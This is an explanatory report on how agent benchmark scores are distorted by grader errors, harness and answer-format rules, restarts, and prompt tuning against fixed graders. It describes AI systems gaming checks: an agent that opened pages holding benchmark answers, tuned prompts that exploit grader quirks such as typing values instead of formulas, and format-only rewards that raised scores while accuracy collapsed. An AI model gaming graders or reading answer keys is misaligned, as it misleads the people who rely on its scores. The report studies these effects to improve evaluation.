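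The same guide gives an example of grader error from a τ²-bench flight-booking task. Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the task's policy and got the customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had planned, but the grader counted the run as a failure. Whether the grader was wrong depends on whether the airline would want its agent to use the loophole.

### Same tasks, different rules

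Two teams can test the same model on the same tasks and get very different scores without either making a mistake, because their protocols set different but sensible rules.

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *UniACE*, moved seven agent benchmarks into one shared harness while keeping the original tasks and success criteria. They then compared their results with published ones:

| Benchmark | Model | Published (%) | Shared harness (%) |
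| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AgentBench, database tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.7 | 63.3 |
| AgentBench, database tasks | Llama 2 70B | 13.0 | 55.5 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| τ-bench, retail | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |
| τ²-bench, retail | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 81.1 | 45.6 |

The database tasks are the clearest example of a format effect. AgentBench originally required the model to write each action as text in a set pattern, which a program then tried to parse. The shared harness uses structured tool calls instead. Zhu and colleagues conclude from the run records that GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 26.6 points largely because fewer of its actions were unreadable. A more lenient parser for the final answer could not have recovered these points, as with the malformed tool calls in Wan and colleagues' training runs.

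The τ-bench results show that a shared harness can also favor some models over others. GPT-3.5 Turbo overtook GPT-4o by 27 points, although GPT-4o is newer and generally stronger. Zhu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o wrote longer responses, which delayed its tool calls or didn't fit the required format. If so, the new harness replaced one format requirement with another that happened to suit the weaker model.

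These comparisons also vary more than format. The published scores come from earlier experiments, and the shared harness uses different prompts and error handling. Zhu and colleagues state that agents had at most 20 steps, but their results include averages of up to 34.6 steps, so the actual limit is unclear. They inferred the causes by reading run records, not by changing one rule at a time.

The number of attempts allowed can also change a score. In *Glasseek*, Pang, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with 9 billion parameters and tested it on BrowseComp. It answered 54.5 percent of the questions correctly on its first attempt and 61.6 percent with restarts. If the agent reached the limit of 500 turns without a final answer, the harness erased its working memory and started again, for up to five attempts in all. Any final answer, right or wrong, ended the process, so the harness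 never used the answer key to decide whether to restart.

Pang and colleagues explain why this can favor some agents. Let p be the chance of solving a question in one attempt and e the chance of running out of turns. With up to K attempts, and assuming that p and e are the same for every question and attempt, the chance of success is

R = p × (1 − e^K) / (1 − e).

In the paper's example, p is 0.4, e is 0.2 and K is 6, which gives a score of about 0.50 instead of 0.40. An agent with the same p that gave a wrong answer whenever it got stuck would never get a restart, so its score would stay at 0.40. The rule therefore favors agents that keep searching over agents that commit to an answer, even when both are equally likely to be right on a single attempt.

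The formula implies that about 11 or 12 percent of attempts in Glasseek's results ran out of turns. The real figure is probably higher, because the questions on which the agent runs out of turns are likely to be the ones it has the least chance of solving on a new attempt.

In the paper's main comparison, Pang and colleagues report that their agent beats Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 59.2 percent on BrowseComp. Their agent beats that score only with restarts, scoring 61.6 percent with them and 54.5 percent without. The Gemini figure comes from another report with its own settings, so neither comparison is exact.

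Restarts are legitimate, because a user willing to wait would benefit from the extra correct answers and Pang and colleagues disclose both scores. But a question could take up to 2,500 turns, and they recommend comparing agents by their average score on single attempts or under one total limit on turns. The paper's main results table nevertheless uses the score with restarts.

### What readers could have noticed

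Readers can allow for such effects only if whoever publishes a score also reports how they produced it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) checked how often this happens in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*. They had found two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. The reports used different harnesses, and after an afternoon of reading, the researchers still could not tell whether the scores were comparable.

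One audit covered eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older benchmarks with fixed questions. For each item, a paper received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none.

| Item | Agent benchmarks (8) | Fixed-question benchmarks (4) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | not applicable |
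| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

The breakdown of failures is the most useful item for spotting format effects. AgentBench was the only agent benchmark with full marks for it. Its paper reports how many runs ended because of an invalid format, an invalid action, or a limit on turns or text length. These counts showed that some failures involved the form of an action, years before Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of changing the format. GAIA's paper scored zero on this item, so readers can't tell from it how many answers were marked wrong only because of their format.

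In Moghadasi and Ghaderi's table, the harness item, which doesn't apply to the older benchmarks, slightly raises the agent papers' average, though they suggest that it lowers it. The agent papers did better on that item than they did overall, and without it their average would be 0.36.

The survey is small, and one person did all the scoring in a single pass. Some decisions were close, and the researchers acknowledge that a second auditor could reasonably change two or three scores. The survey also covers only the papers that introduced the benchmarks. Later papers and leaderboards reporting results on the same benchmarks may disclose more or less.

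A perfect score on the five items would not have exposed HAL's missing grades, because none of them covers how many of the runs the grader actually read. Liu calls this the graded fraction and proposes publishing it beside every score. It is rarely available now. *Rollout Cards*, a survey of 50 code repositories that Liu cites, found none that reported failed or skipped runs. HAL disclosed much more than most projects. Liu could find the faults because anyone could download HAL's logs, but the faults remained until an outsider recalculated the scores.

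### How common the errors are

Audits like these show that serious errors occur on well-run leaderboards, but not how common the errors are. Liu examined only two leaderboards, and such audits are possible only where the maintainers publish their logs. Researchers are also more likely to write a paper about an audit that finds errors than about one that doesn't. Liu expects many more cases because other benchmarks, like these two, grade a run only after it ends and change their graders while keeping old results. These similarities are a good reason to look for errors elsewhere, but they aren't enough to estimate how often errors occur.

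Most audits also look for mistakes in only one direction. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs from five benchmarks, all with an official score of zero, and sorted them into real agent failures, wrong verdicts, broken tasks and cases without enough evidence. The audit could therefore find good runs scored as failures, but not bad runs scored as passes. The CORE-Bench corrections have the same limitation because they too concern answers that the grader had marked wrong.

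Some errors inflate agents' scores. Pang and colleagues found that one open model, Agents-A1, had opened web pages containing benchmark answers in 11.2 percent of its runs. When they blocked such pages, its BrowseComp score fell from 63.4 to 58.3 percent. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir and colleagues, 2026) lists shortcuts among the problems that researchers should still investigate in CORE-Bench now that agents score close to the maximum.

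The closest figure to an error rate comes from ordinary question answering. *Jais 3* (2026), a paper on a family of Arabic language models, reports that three LLM judges examined 15 sets of test questions, and the 5.3 percent of questions that all three considered flawed were removed. One answer key gave NATO 15 members instead of 32. The 5.3 percent covers faulty questions and answer keys, not correct answers that lost credit because of their format. The paper also reports switching to an LLM judge because rigid answer extraction can reject correct answers, but it gives no error rate for the old method. Estimating the rate for agents would require a random sample of leaderboard entries, including both passed and failed runs.

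## How much of the gain from reinforcement learning is answer format

Reinforcement learning can raise a model's score without improving its answers, because the model can learn to put them where the grading code can extract them. Lyu measured the size of this effect in publicly released question-answering models. These models cannot search the web or run code, so the results don't show how large the effect is for search agents. There is less evidence on search agents, and part of what looks like formatting in their case is a real skill.

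### Two readings of the same answers

Lyu tested two models on 500 multiple-choice science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark. The base model was Qwen2.5-7B before any reinforcement learning, and the trained model was a version of it that the SimpleRL-Zoo project had trained on mathematics problems. On a question about a runner's average speed, the base model ended its response with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." The trained model put the letter B in a LaTeX box. Both answers are right, but an extractor that accepts only boxed answers credits only the trained model.

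To find out how much this matters, Lyu scored the same outputs with two extractors. The *harness extractor* is a copy of one from public evaluation or training code. The *fixed extractor*, which Lyu wrote, accepts an answer in the box or in the text. If A is a model's accuracy, with h for the harness extractor and f for the fixed one, then

reported gain = A_h(trained) − A_h(base)

fixed-extractor gain = A_f(trained) − A_f(base).

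As before, the format gain is the first minus the second, and the format share is the format gain divided by the reported gain.

On the ARC-Challenge questions, the reported gain is 30.6 points with the box-only extractor, but the gain is only 9.8 points with the fixed extractor. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68 percent. To combine several comparisons, Lyu divides the sum of the format gains by the sum of the reported gains, so a comparison with a tiny reported gain can't dominate the result.

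The fixed extractor looks for a letter in a box, after a phrase such as "the answer is", alone on a line, or after "option" or "choice". If it finds none, it marks the response wrong. Although this rule is the same for both models, it can favor one of them. On these questions, the extractor found no answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses but in only 7 of the trained model's. A different extractor found the correct letter in 43 of those 56, mostly because the base model had written out an option in full on its own line. When language models read both models' responses to a sample of 80 questions, they judged 90 percent correct for each model. The real improvement was therefore probably smaller than 9.8 points, and the share of the gain due to format higher than 68 percent.

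### Most of the gain at 7 billion parameters

The main result covers ARC-Challenge and two broader multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. All three are out of domain, meaning they test something other than the mathematics the models trained on. Developers often cite gains on such benchmarks as evidence that reinforcement learning on mathematics improves general reasoning.

Lyu compared seven trained models with the five base models they came from, using two prompts and four harness extractors. The pooled result includes only comparisons where the reported gain was clear and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both. This left 46 comparisons from four pairs of models, all with about 7 billion parameters. The average gain was 22.5 points with the harness extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share was 82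 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 77 to 87 percent.

The share depends somewhat on the selection rule. Pooling every readable comparison with a nonzero reported change, including losses, lowers it to 75 percent. The result also depends heavily on one model family, because the three pairs based on Qwen models account for 98.5 percent of the total reported gain.

The cause is that trained models put their answers in a box more often. Among out-of-domain responses that the fixed extractor could read, about 27 percent of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58 percent of the trained models'. On two sets of mathematics problems with free-form answers, base and trained models both used the box in about 96 percent of readable responses, so the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain.

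This helps explain an apparent conflict with Chang and colleagues. Lyu summarizes their paper as finding that most of the gain under a strict scorer, even within the training domain, came from closing the gap between strict and lenient scores. That requires a wide gap before training, and Lyu's mathematics results had almost none.

### A check by other readers

The fixed extractor was Lyu's own, so its rules could have produced the result. To check this, Lyu had two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses and report the option chosen in each. They saw the question and the response, but not the answer key or the name of the model that wrote the response. A third Claude model settled their disagreements. The format share was 77 percent when these readings replaced the fixed extractor.

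When the fixed extractor found a letter, the readers found the same letter 98.6 percent of the time. The readers measured a slightly larger real gain from training because of the responses in which the extractor found no letter. The trained models answered 52 percent of these correctly, and the base models 39 percent.

The test of whether the readers agreed with the extractor was inconclusive by the criteria Lyu had set in advance. The sample is too small to show whether 77 and 82 percent really differ, and no person has checked the readings. Still, the estimated share of the reported gain due to format is about four-fifths with both the fixed-rule extractor and the language models, which share none of its code.

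### Asking for the box, and changing the extractor

Asking both the base and trained models to box the answer letter lowered the format share only a little, from 86 percent to 79 percent. Even with that instruction, only 45 percent of the base models' readable responses contained a box, compared with 70 percent of the trained models'.

Lyu also tried a third prompt on one pair of models and one benchmark. It replaced the default system message (the standing instructions before the user's question) with a request for a boxed letter. The share of the gain attributed to format fell to 31 percent, compared with 88 and 86 percent for that pair under the other two prompts. But little of the remaining gain came from better knowledge. The base model gave no readable answer in 45 percent of its responses, and the trained model in 24 percent. When they did answer, they were almost equally accurate,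 at 55.8 and 56.7 percent. Training had mainly taught the model to commit to an answer. Users would value that, so it is reasonable not to count it as format, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning about the questions.

The choice of extractor had a larger effect than the choice between the two main prompts. The table shows the gains measured with five extractors on the same ARC-Challenge responses.

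| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH evaluation code | last box | +30.6 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | box or stated answer | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | box first, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| simple-evals | a line starting "Answer:" | −1.8 |

The same training run showed a large gain, a modest gain or a slight loss, depending on the extractor. Across all combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the median difference between the largest and smallest gains measured with harness extractors was 15 points. The share of the gain attributed to format also varied, from about 85 percent with the two box-only extractors to 56 percent with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor, which finds more of the base models' answers.

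The 82 percent figure doesn't estimate how much of any published gain is due to format, because Lyu generated new outputs with new prompts and applied the box-first extractors to benchmarks that the extractors' own repositories mostly don't use them for. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the SimpleRL-Zoo paper reports that MMLU accuracy rose from 38.0 to 56.6 percent, a gain of 18.6 points. On Lyu's outputs, with the prompt that asks for a box, accuracy rises by 31.8 points with a box-only extractor and by 3.8 points with the fixed extractor, but falls by 12.2 points with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. None of these matches the published figure, and measuring how much of that gain came from format would require the original outputs.

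But the same effect could also affect published results. Lyu looked at 18 recent releases and found 17 sets of out-of-domain multiple-choice results. Developers produced 13 of them by extracting answers from generated text. They produced one by comparing the probabilities that the model assigned to the options, which avoids extraction, and didn't explain how they obtained the other three.

### A larger model with almost no format gain

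The result did not hold for Qwen2.5-32B before and after training with DAPO, a different reinforcement learning recipe. This was the only larger pair with enough clear gains to analyze. Its format share was 2.1 percent, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9 percent. Lyu had declared beforehand that a share under 40 percent would limit the main finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer.

When asked to box its answer, the 32B base model did so in 99 percent of its responses, compared with 42 percent for the smaller base models, so training could do little to improve its compliance. Without the request, the DAPO model boxed only 15 percent of its responses, so it hadn't picked up the habit of unprompted boxing that inflated the smaller models' scores. The two groups differ in size, training recipe and developer, and a single pair isn't enough to tell which of these caused the difference.

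A format share is a difference between two totals, so a value near zero, such as the 2.1 percent, doesn't prove that the harness extractor read the answers properly. Seven of the nine comparisons behind that figure used the prompt that doesn't ask for a box. With that prompt, the box-only MATH extractor could read at most 3 percent of the base model's responses and 12 to 19 percent of the trained model's. It reported gains of 9.8 to 12.2 points, which came from the trained model's few boxed answers. The fixed extractor read most of the responses and found gains of 10.4 to 12.8 points. Lyu points out that the two sets of gains are about the same size but don't rest on the same answers. The 32B model did improve, but the box-only extractor got roughly the right number largely by coincidence.

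A pilot with Llama-3.1-8B shows that the fixed extractor can fail too. Training moved the model's answers out of the places the extractor searches, and the score measured with it fell by 19 points over 100 questions. The score did not change with a box-only extractor and rose by 5 points with another harness extractor. Among the responses that the fixed extractor could read, accuracy was 73.8 percent before training and 75.5 percent after. Lyu excluded this pair from the main result because the share of responses the extractor could read differed too much before and after training.

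*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes another loss that depended on the answer format. All 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed to have become 3.0 points worse at commonsense questions. When the researchers asked the same 300 questions again and allowed only a letter as the answer, the loss became a gain of 1.7 points, and they withdrew the claim. The letter-only prompt also stopped the models from reasoning at length, so it changed more than the form of the answer. It was unusable for logic questions because it pushed the base model's accuracy below chance.

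### Earlier doubts about reasoning gains

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier retested models that reported large improvements in mathematics. One popular benchmark, AIME 2024, has only 30 problems, so a single answer is worth 3.3 points. Across runs that differed only in the random seed, scores had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. Different hardware moved scores by up to 8 points. When models were tested under the same standard procedure, reinforcement learning brought little or no significant gain to those that had already learned from a stronger model's worked solutions, though it did help some base models. Most of this is noise rather than an effect of format, but it means that some of the gains people might try to divide between format and other causes never existed.

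Other work from 2025 linked reported gains directly to answer format. Lyu cites an essay by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu, who compared the base-model accuracies in seven reinforcement learning papers with official figures. Most of the papers reported lower accuracies, partly because of answer format and parsing, and a low starting point makes any later gain look larger. Lyu also cites Rulin Shao and colleagues, who rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B only for producing a box. Its score on the MATH-500 benchmark rose by 13.8 points, about half the gain from rewarding correct answers. Xiaomi's remark that early training mostly adapts a model to the extractor is also from 2025.

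Gupta and Joshi describe a result that weakens the evidence from the format-only reward that half of the gain was format. Random rewards raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The gain from random rewards was larger than the gain from the format reward, even though random rewards don't favor boxed answers. These gains largely disappeared on a newer benchmark, and models from two other families improved little or got worse.

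Gupta and Joshi list three competing explanations. A detail of the training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already has, in this case reasoning in code-like steps. The model may have already seen the test problems, since it could complete 54.6 percent of MATH-500 problems from their first 60 percent. Or the outcome may depend on how strong the model was before this training. They consider the question open, partly because the studies used different prompts. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), for example, used a prompt that told models to box their answers, as its grader required, so training should have had less to teach them about format. Some of the gain may still come from format, since the 7B base models often ignored a similar instruction.

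A reward for format alone can also sharply reduce a model's accuracy. In a small open experiment, a researcher trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school mathematics problems. The reward depended only on whether the answer was between the right tags, so a tagged answer got the same reward whether or not it was correct. Format compliance rose from 0.438 to about 0.97 within 20 steps and reached 1.000 by step 100, while accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

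When the same researcher instead rewarded accuracy, using a lenient extractor to read the answers, compliance with the tags fell from 0.390 to 0.062 and accuracy improved. A reward weighted 70 percent on accuracy and 30 percent on compliance raised both. The exact figures are uncertain because each setting was run only once and tested on 50 problems. But the earlier fall in accuracy, from about 23 percent to 2.5 percent, is large, and a developer who watched only the reward would have missed it because the reward showed a perfect score.

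### Being read and operating a tool

A search agent's format includes its tool calls as well as its final answer. If an agent already finds the right paper and learns to put the title between answer tags, a person who reads its responses gets nothing new. In the score equation, this change raises r, the share of correct answers that get credit. But if an agent's searches were failing because it left out a bracket, and training corrects the mistake, the agent can open pages it couldn't reach before. This is a real ability, even though the model only learned punctuation, and it raises c, the share of tasks solved.

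The ability may be tied to one harness, though. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, trained search agents in two call formats. In one, the agent writes calls in JSON, as the two models in the table below had learned to do in earlier training. In the other, it puts the query between simple tags described in the prompt. They compared four training methods, using the same training questions throughout. Search-R1 rewards only the final answer, while the other three also try to assign credit to individual steps. The scores are average exact-match percentages across five question sets.

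| Training method | Qwen3-8B, JSON | Qwen3-8B, tags | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, JSON | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, tags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 49.5 | 42.4 | 45.2 | 39.6 |
| GiGPO | 47.2 | 45.4 | 44.6 | 41.2 |
| IGPO | 49.1 | 42.9 | 33.8 | 38.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 44.6 | 44.9 | 41.8 | 41.3 |

The familiar JSON format did better in six of the eight comparisons, by up to 7.1 points. The format also changed how the methods ranked. With Qwen3-8B, Search-R1 came first when the calls were in JSON and last when they were in tags. Comparing IGPO trained with JSON calls to Search-R1 in its original tag format would put IGPO 6.7 points ahead. With JSON for both, IGPO is 0.4 points behind. Zhao and colleagues recommend keeping the call format the same in such comparisons.

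A familiar format isn't available to every model. When Zhao and colleagues tried JSON calls with Qwen2.5-7B-Base, which has had no instruction training, the model couldn't reliably write valid JSON, and training failed completely in all three setups they tried. With the simpler tags, the same model reached 45.5 percent under Search-R1, higher than either of the instruction-trained models in that format. The JSON failure alone would have been weak evidence about the model's capacity to search.

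### A missing library

Missing source documents also had a hidden influence on these scores. Many studies let agents search a fixed copy of Wikipedia from 2018. Zhao and colleagues found that this copy lacked 295,331 of the documents that question writers had marked as evidence, leaving 3,321 of the 9,000 training questions without their supporting documents. The agent trained with Search-R1 still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. In 866 cases, some attempts were right and others wrong, so training reinforced whatever the correct attempts had done, including their useless searches.

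Training on a repaired copy of the corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus mattered more than the training method, but the two effects overlap in size, since the best and worst methods were 4.9 points apart on Qwen3-8B with JSON calls. Their explanation for the corpus effect is convincing because when they removed the unanswerable questions from training, the choice of corpus changed scores by only about a point or less.

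They also tested whether training had made the agents better at writing search queries. At each step of a trained agent's run, they gave the search history to the original model, asked it for the next query, and compared the documents that the two queries found. With three of the four methods, the trained agent's queries found fewer of the supporting documents than the original model's. Search-R1's queries found 37 percent of them, compared with 42 percent for the original model's. Only GiGPO improved, from 40 to 50 percent. Much of what these agents learned must therefore be something other than writing better queries. They may have become better at deciding when to search, at using what they found, or at following the protocol and writing an answer that an exact-match grader accepts. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

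### Learning the protocol first

In *Evaluate-as-Action*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate learning a format from learning to reason. Their protocol, EvalAct, requires an agent to rate its search results from 0 to 10 after every search. The harness then returns advice based on the rating, such as to rewrite the query after a low rating. An attempt that breaks the protocol earns no reward.

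The table compares versions of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with and without a warm-up. In the warm-up, the model imitates 2,000 example runs by DeepSeek-V3.2 that follow the protocol. "Ordinary" reinforcement learning lets the agent search freely, without the ratings. The scores are exact-match rates averaged over four sets of questions that require several facts.

| Warm-up | Reinforcement learning | Score (%) |
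| --- | --- | --- |
| No | None | 14.2 |
| Yes | None | 24.8 |
| No | Ordinary | 33.1 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 33.5 |
| No | EvalAct | 17.1 |
| Yes | EvalAct | 41.0 |

The warm-up alone added 10.6 points and sharply reduced the number of tool calls that the harness couldn't parse. Ordinary reinforcement learning after the warm-up brought the total gain to 19.3 points. The warm-up therefore accounted for 55 percent of the gain, but this is not a format share in Lyu's sense. DeepSeek's example runs also show how to break up a question and use evidence, so the model could have learned more from them than how to format a tool call. And when a tool call fails to parse, the agent gets no search results, which changing how the grader reads the final answer would not fix.

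The warm-up made almost no difference to the final result of ordinary reinforcement learning (33.5 percent with it and 33.1 percent without). The agent could apparently learn a simple protocol from rewards alone. It could not learn the stricter protocol this way, reaching only 17.1 percent without the warm-up, compared with 41.0 percent with it. This fits the exception in the theory of format learning, in which training has little to reinforce if an agent almost never produces the required form. The 17.1 percent mostly reflects the agent's failure to learn the procedure, so that result alone could make rating search results look like a worse idea than it is.

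The two versions that had the warm-up differ by 7.5 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the ratings add. When Shu and colleagues dropped a further change to the training algorithm, the gain fell by 1.2 points. The gain includes the effect of the harness's advice, so it reflects the whole procedure and not just the model's own judgment.

### When a language model supplies the reward

Wan and colleagues report that an extra reward for correct format is unnecessary. They first rewarded their search agent for word overlap between its answer and the correct one, so a wrong answer that shared most of its words with the correct one could still earn a high reward. Replacing this reward with the verdict of a cheap LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, substantially improved the agent. They then added a small bonus for runs that ended with an answer in the required format, whether or not the answer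 was correct, but it had almost no effect on performance.

Format still mattered. The judge saw an answer only if it was between the right tags, and a run without one earned zero, so the main reward already penalized a missing answer. The agent also started from an instruction-trained model, which could presumably follow the format some of the time. Under these conditions, adding a separate reward for format produced no further gain.

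After training, recoverable tool-call errors still lowered the agent's average score by about one percentage point. The score rose from 69.9 to 71.1 percent when Wan and colleagues let the agent recover from malformed calls, either through an automatic repair or by trying again after an error message. The researchers did not report the same comparison for the agent before training, which would have shown how much of its improvement came from making fewer such errors.

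The final scores came from a different judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with the training judge on 97.6 percent of answers. A manual check of 100 of its verdicts also found strong agreement. This makes it unlikely that the improvement came mostly from wording. But the two judges are closely related and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement can't rule out that the agent learned to exploit those mistakes.

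### A score that fell because the agent stopped answering

The study closest to a split between protocol and substance in a search agent concerns a loss. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to search Wikipedia with a word-overlap reward, and at some point its score collapsed. They separated the score into two parts:

score = share of questions answered × accuracy on answered questions.

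The share of questions for which the agent submitted an answer fell sharply, while its accuracy on those questions stayed fairly stable. From the overall score alone, the agent would have seemed to have lost its ability to search.

Xu and colleagues attribute this to "answer avoidance", because a missing answer and a wrong one both earn zero. That can't be the whole reason, since only an attempt can earn more than zero, and the reward therefore gives the agent no incentive to withhold an answer. Training was also more stable with an exact-match reward, which treats missing answers the same way. Still, deducting 0.1 for a run without a search and 0.1 for one without an answer raised the final agent's average exact-match score from 39.1 to 42.9 percent, compared with 42.2 percent for an agent trained with an exact-match reward.

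Here a reward for following the protocol helped, whereas Wan and colleagues found no benefit. The two results are compatible, because Wan and colleagues used a different reward and their agent wasn't collapsing in the same way. The formula also doesn't show which questions the agent skipped. Stable accuracy on the questions it answered suggests that it wasn't skipping only hard ones, but accuracy could also have stayed stable if the agent became worse at searching while skipping more of the questions it would have got wrong.

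None of these studies of search agents reports how much of its gain came from answer format. The Zhao, Shu and Xu teams all used exact matching for their main results, so some of the gain could come from the format of the final answers. Measuring that share would require applying a second reader to outputs from before and after training. Zhao's team has released its trained models, so others could generate the outputs without repeating the training. A second reader would still not detect any gain from better tool calls.

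## What happens when agents are tuned against a fixed grader

Developers can raise an agent's score without training the underlying model. They usually edit the prompt, the harness or the notes the agent carries from task to task, rerun the benchmark, and keep the edit if the score goes up. AI systems can do this editing too, and some also choose the data and run the training for other models.

Each round of tuning is scored by the same grader, so an edit that only fits the grader's quirks looks like progress. Suppose a developer notices that GAIA's grading program marks "90 participants" wrong, so the developer tells the agent to leave out units. The score rises, but the agent is no better at finding enrollment counts.

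### Propose, score, select

In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) studied seven methods that automate this kind of tuning. In each, a language model called the proposer writes candidate changes. Usually a selector then scores the changed agent on a set of tasks and accepts candidates that do better. The model's weights never change. Four of the methods edit text, such as prompts, memories or "skills" (written instructions for a type of task), and three edit the harness. SkillOpt-Lite, for example, makes one edit to a skill document per round and runs the agent once on each validation task. If the score rises by at least two points, the edited document becomes the new baseline.

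Agents don't act the same way twice, so these scores are noisy. Zeng and colleagues split the variance of a score into two parts:

Var(score) = σ² + τ².

The first part, σ², is evaluation noise, the variation from scoring the same prompt or harness again. The second, τ², is the variation from rerunning the whole tuning method and getting a different prompt or harness. A developer checking whether a finished prompt beats the old one has to account only for σ², while a researcher comparing two tuning methods has to account for both.

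Zeng and colleagues measured them in 1,030 complete tuning runs with six models, scoring each result 8 or 16 times. The four benchmarks were ALFWorld (simulated household chores), SpreadsheetBench (editing workbooks), OfficeQA (questions about US Treasury bulletins) and Terminal-Bench. The standard deviation σ was between 1.0 and 3.7 points on the first three and reached 4.5 on Terminal-Bench, while τ ranged from 0 to 12.3.

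These figures determine how many times a researcher must run each method to detect a true difference of Δ points:

N ≥ 2 (z₁ + z₂)² (τ² + σ²) / Δ².

With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84, so 2(z₁ + z₂)² is about 15.7. On Terminal-Bench, the score from running a method once and grading it once has a typical standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Detecting a 3.4-point difference therefore takes about 23 runs of each method (15.7 × 4.1² / 3.4²). Detecting the same difference takes about 19 runs on ALFWorld, 10 on OfficeQA and 5 on SpreadsheetBench.

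The 3.4-point figure is the median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor, across 171 results from nine papers. None of these results included a variance estimate, and only six averaged over more than one tuning run. In a simulation with one run per method, the top scorer on Terminal-Bench was really the best of the four text-editing methods only 33 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for a random guess.

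Scoring each finished prompt many times would reduce the 23 runs on Terminal-Bench to about 3, but it can't correct a faulty grader. In this analysis, a prompt's "true quality" is the average score the grader would give it over many attempts, so a prompt that exploits a quirk of the grader has high true quality, and repeated scoring would confirm its gain.

### Good candidates that selection misses

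Zeng and colleagues' central claim is that proposers supply improvements, but tuning stalls because selectors can't recognize them. To test whether proposers supply improvements, they had one write 100 skills based on ten Terminal-Bench tasks and tried each skill 16 times on ten other tasks. A randomly chosen skill gave an estimated success rate of 49.2 percent, while choosing the best of the 100 for each task gave 61.8 percent. Some of that difference is luck, because choosing the best of 100 identical skills in the same way would give an estimated 58.4 percent. The remaining 3.4 points are evidence that some skills really were better.

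They also point to one skill that scored 57.5 percent across all ten tasks, 8.3 points above the average. This is weaker evidence because, with 160 attempts per skill, the best of 100 equally good skills would probably score 6 to 10 points above the average by chance.

On a second pool of 100 skills, a selector that compared two skills using the result of one attempt with each picked the better one only 49.7 percent of the time. LLM judges that read the trajectories did no better, at 45 to 49 percent. Skills that made the agent worse were 30.5 percent of the pool but 62.1 percent of those accepted based on their scores. The 62.1 percent figure is so uncertain that selecting by score may have been no worse than accepting skills at random.

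Such errors add up over a tuning run. Zeng and colleagues scored every intermediate version from 16 finished Terminal-Bench runs again, eight times per validation task instead of once. The scores recorded during tuning had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but the repeated scoring gave changes between +0.4 and −3.2 points. The agents had therefore stayed about the same or become slightly worse. All of these tests of proposing and selecting used Terminal-Bench, so selectors may do better on less noisy benchmarks.

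A selector that misses a 3-point improvement can still detect a 30-point one. Changes in form, such as an instruction on how to write the answer, can produce gains that large because they affect nearly every task. An instruction on how to recover a damaged database helps with only a few. Noisy selection therefore favors changes in form, even if the proposer also writes plenty of useful advice.

### One added sentence

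Some published methods do report gains of 10 to 40 points. To find the source of such gains, Zeng and colleagues audited large gains on twelve benchmarks with three models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and GPT-5.6 Luna, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They searched the tuned prompts for the one instruction that seemed most responsible and added only that to the original prompt. In the 27 model-benchmark pairs with a gain above 3 points, the single instruction recovered a median of 90 percent of the gain.

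The version of SpreadsheetBench's grader released with one of the tuning methods read workbooks without recalculating them, so a cell containing a formula looked empty. An agent would fail if it entered a correct formula for a total but pass if it typed the total as a number. GPT-5.4 nano scored 33.5 percent with its original prompt and 64.6 percent after full tuning. It scored 62.5 percent when the only change was an added rule that begins, "Write computed literal values into the answer cells, never Excel formula strings."

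Zeng and colleagues then repaired the grader by recalculating each workbook before the comparison, as the benchmark's official evaluation does. The original agent's score rose to 58.0 percent and the tuned agent's to 64.7 percent, which reduced the gain from tuning from 31 points to 7. They also repaired seven other benchmarks, in most cases by restoring official rules or accepting answers that two LLM judges agreed matched the key. The table shows GPT-5.6 Luna's results on seven of the eight repaired benchmarks.

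| Benchmark | What the released version rewarded | Gain from tuning | Gain from one rule | Tuning gain after repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpreadsheetBench | numbers instead of formulas | +38.4 | +39.9 | +5.9 |
| AIME 2025 | a bare integer | +39.5 | +57.8 | +2.5 |
| LiveMathematicianBench | one recurring answer option | +36.8 | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| OfficeQA | a bare value | +21.1 | +21.4 | −0.1 |
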